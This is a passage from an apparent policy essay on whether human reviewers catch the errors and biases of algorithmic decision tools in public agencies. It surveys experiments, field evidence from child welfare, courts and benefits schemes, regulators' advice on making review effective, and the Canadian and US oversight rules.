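Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people to work with a tool would have to test the combination, not just the tool. It would first run laboratory tests with members of the public, then test the officials who would use the tool, and keep monitoring them after launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the tool went into use. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

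The disability tool would probably fail Green's test, because deciding what an eight-month gap in treatment means takes discretion and the formula cannot take the doctor's letter into account. Officers would then decide these claims without the score.

### Objections to Green's argument

Human review has purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, links oversight to fairness, which it defines as including accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. On this view, a claimant may be owed a hearing from someone who can answer for the decision, even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a good reason to keep people involved, but it does not help a claimant if the officer looked only at the software's score.

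Reviewers' poor results may also reflect poor working conditions. Green accepts that research could improve oversight, but says how much is an open empirical question. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that EU rules do too little to ensure the quality of oversight. That criticism supports stricter rules for reviewers at least as much as it supports relying on them less.

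A weakness of Green's proposed tests is that officials might do well in a quiet laboratory but badly at work with 40 files waiting. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to examine how people oversee AI at work. Monitoring after launch could reveal whether officials do worse on the job, but by then the agency would have spent its money and moved its staff.

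Another response is to keep human reviewers but plan for their failures. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes such a scheme, which Johann Laux calls "institutionalised distrust". It includes rotating the overseers, having several people decide together, letting affected people go to court, and publishing tests of how well the oversight works. Laux and Green both want organisations to justify their tools and publish evidence, but Green would allow a tool only if there is evidence that the review works.

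### Experiments on officials and professionals

Green's article predates several of the most relevant experiments, including three from the Netherlands that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

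The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence. It is hard to detect from an override rate, because a biased reviewer may override the system as often as a fair one does, but in different people's cases.

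The researchers found neither automation bias nor selective adherence in the third experiment, which involved 1,345 civil servants. They suggest, but did not test, that officials had become more alert because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities, with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a study by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, of discrimination in hiring and lending. The researchers first had 528 people do sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" version used gender, nationality,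 age, education, income and an interview score, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. They earned more if the people they chose had performed well. About a third had no AI advice, a third saw the fair AI's advice and a third saw the generic AI's. The team warned the last group that relying on the advice could lead them to discriminate.

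| Advice | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | No clear preference | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The team saw this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still turned a preference for women into one for men, which shows that reviewers can often disagree with a system and still pass on its bias.

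This experiment also shows that "error" can mean either discrimination or inaccurate prediction. The generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair ones, and most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. A reviewer who corrected the discrimination might therefore have made more prediction errors. The team ran the experiments online with artificial tasks, although the EDPS calls them field experiments. In January 2025, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* concluded that organisations should move from relying on individual overseers to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI bias.

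People followed biased advice much more closely in a University of Washington experiment described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. The 528 participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, with names and affiliations that signalled their race. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose the racial groups at equal rates. When the simulated AI strongly favoured one group, they followed it up to 90% of the time. The equal credentials may explain much of the difference from the European result, since the advice was almost the only thing that set the candidates apart, but many real shortlists are just as close.

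A broader review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited in *Humanwashing* (2026), covered more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, though not necessarily worse than people working without AI. It tended to do better than people alone when they were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Human review is therefore most promising where officers have important information that the system lacks.

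### Evidence from public agencies

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool shows them a score for how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used a technical fault that had made the tool display some wrong scores. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

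The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed the errors because they had other information, including the caller's account, but they did not catch every one. The study did not measure whether each child was safe, but it did examine real decisions made under normal working conditions.

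Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues later examined four years of decisions at the same agency and reported in 2022 that staff had reduced a racial disparity. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose reports the agency investigated was 9%, but would have been 20% if the agency had followed the tool alone. This shows that staff can offset a tool's bias as well as add to it, although a smaller gap does not prove that each decision was more accurate.

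American judges have a poorer record. Green cites evidence from several places that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that later work on sentencing by Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also found that race helped predict whether judges departed from a tool's advice.

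The tools may still have helped the courts. *Man and machine* also describes a 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies, which linked risk assessment tools to small reductions in incarceration and reoffending. Other reforms at the same time could explain some of these reductions.

Judges also vary widely around the average. In a 2025 study of bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, but the other 10% did better. The successful judges were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked. An agency that measured its officers this way could learn from the most successful ones and might limit overrides by the others.

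Other agencies had reviewers who rarely questioned the system or had little chance to. London police judged live facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, according to research that Green cites. The EDPS report gives three more examples:

- **Spain:** An external audit found that police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases.
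- **Poland:** From 2014 to 2019, employment advisers could override a system that sorted job seekers into three groups. They had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides.
- **Australia:** Under the "Robodebt" scheme of 2016 to 2019, many employees processed debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume.

The Spanish figure is the hardest to interpret. If the tool was right 95% of the time and the police caught every error, they would have followed it in 95% of cases. They would also have followed it in 95% of cases if they had overridden it at random in the other 5%. Robodebt is easier to interpret because the method itself was wrong. It often averaged a person's annual income over the year, which created false debts for people with irregular work. Reviewing files one at a time was a poor way to fix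 that, and the government needed to stop using the method.

### Which conditions help

The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), have both published advice on making human review effective. The EDPS followed its 2025 report with a self-assessment list, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The AP announced its guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), after a public consultation. The consultation draft had chapters on human factors, technology and design, process, and governance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on tools for meaningful human intervention*. Both regulators draw on research, but neither has tested whether offices that follow its advice catch more errors.

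*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reviews earlier studies, which found that time pressure and complex tasks may make people rely too much on a system. The EDPS checklist recommends a maximum workload for each shift and no other duties during review. It does not suggest a number, and the right limit would differ between parking permits and disability claims. An agency could find its own limit by giving officers different amounts of time for the same test files.

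**Authority.** Formal power to override is not enough, as the Polish advisers found. In follow-up interviews, the European hiring and lending professionals said they put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Allegheny's staff overrode wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so requiring approval does not necessarily make review useless. The EDPS advises employers to include the power to override in the job description and to let reviewers halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

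**Independent information** is the most promising condition, given the results from Allegheny and the bail courts. Green also cites experiments showing that people can do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. The EDPS suggests that auditors examine whether to hide the output until reviewers have made that preliminary decision. The final Dutch guidance says reviewers should consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The officer in the disability case would have had a better chance of noticing the doctor's letter if he had read the file before seeing the 28.

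It is harder to give reviewers independent information when AI summarises the evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which focuses on policing, argues that agencies cannot both save time through automated analysis and have people carefully judge the same material. The problem is serious but not absolute, because an officer can check a summary faster than reading the whole file if each statement links to a page. But the links do not help the officer find what the summary left out, such as a letter in the file.

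Evidence on whether explanations help reviewers catch errors is mixed. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, described by the EDPS, wrong advice about antidepressants did the most damage when it came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have a reason to make the effort. An explanation is probably most useful when it gives the reviewer a fact to check. For example, an officer who is told that an eight-month gap lowered a score would look for the reason for the gap, but might not if given a list of 40 weights.

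According to the EDPS, research has shown that direct exposure to a system's failures during training can reduce automation bias, but Green's sources found that training does not eliminate it. In the Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of unconscious associations. The EDPS recommends exercises based on known failures and new training whenever the system's logic changes.

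**Feedback on errors.** The European professionals complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had been right. Airports partly solve this problem with Threat Image Projection, which adds fictional weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. Screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends planting errors in a similar way for reviewers of automated decisions, and occasionally testing how they decide without the system.

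A benefits agency could test how often its officers catch errors by giving them invented claims, each containing one known error. If they caught 12 errors in 20 test files, the detection rate would be 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. If they caught 120 in 200, the range would narrow to about 53% to 67%. The agency would have to keep the test files from affecting real people and make them hard to tell apart from real claims.

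The EDPS also recommends that two people independently review decisions with legal effects. If each catches 60% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would catch 84%. The real figure would probably be lower, because two reviewers who see the same misleading score are likely to miss the same errors. Having one of them work without the score would reduce this overlap.

### What the Canadian and US rules require

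The table compares these conditions with Canada's directive, including the wording proposed in 2024, and the current US memorandum, M-25-21.

| Condition | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum |
| Authority | A person makes the final decision at Levels III and IV; the proposal adds a power to override at every level | Human oversight and intervention "suitable" for the use |
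| Independent information | The proposal requires a check of the output's accuracy at Levels III and IV, but does not specify the evidence | No specific rule |
| Explanations for reviewers | Documentation on the system's design and functions from Level II in the 2023 text | Training in how to interpret the output |
| Training | Courses required from Level III in the 2023 text, and training at every level in the proposal, with no express mention of automation bias in either | Required, with no express mention of automation bias |
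| Feedback on errors | Monitoring of outcomes; the proposal adds records of overrides and complaints | Periodic testing of the AI and assessment of its operators |

Both governments are most specific about training, but training alone has had limited success in experiments. They do much less to require that reviewers have independent information, which seems to have helped in Allegheny County and the bail courts. OPM's conditions are stricter, requiring the official to review the whole application, but they apply only to agencies that want to exempt a hiring tool. In the UK, the ICO's draft test also calls for reviewers to consider the relevant data, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch.

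Neither Canada nor the United States requires an agency to show, before launching a system, that its reviewers can find the system's mistakes. US agencies must already assess the people who operate high-impact AI, and they could include planted errors in that assessment to test whether reviewers find them. An agency could then report the share they caught to the official who accepts the system's risk.
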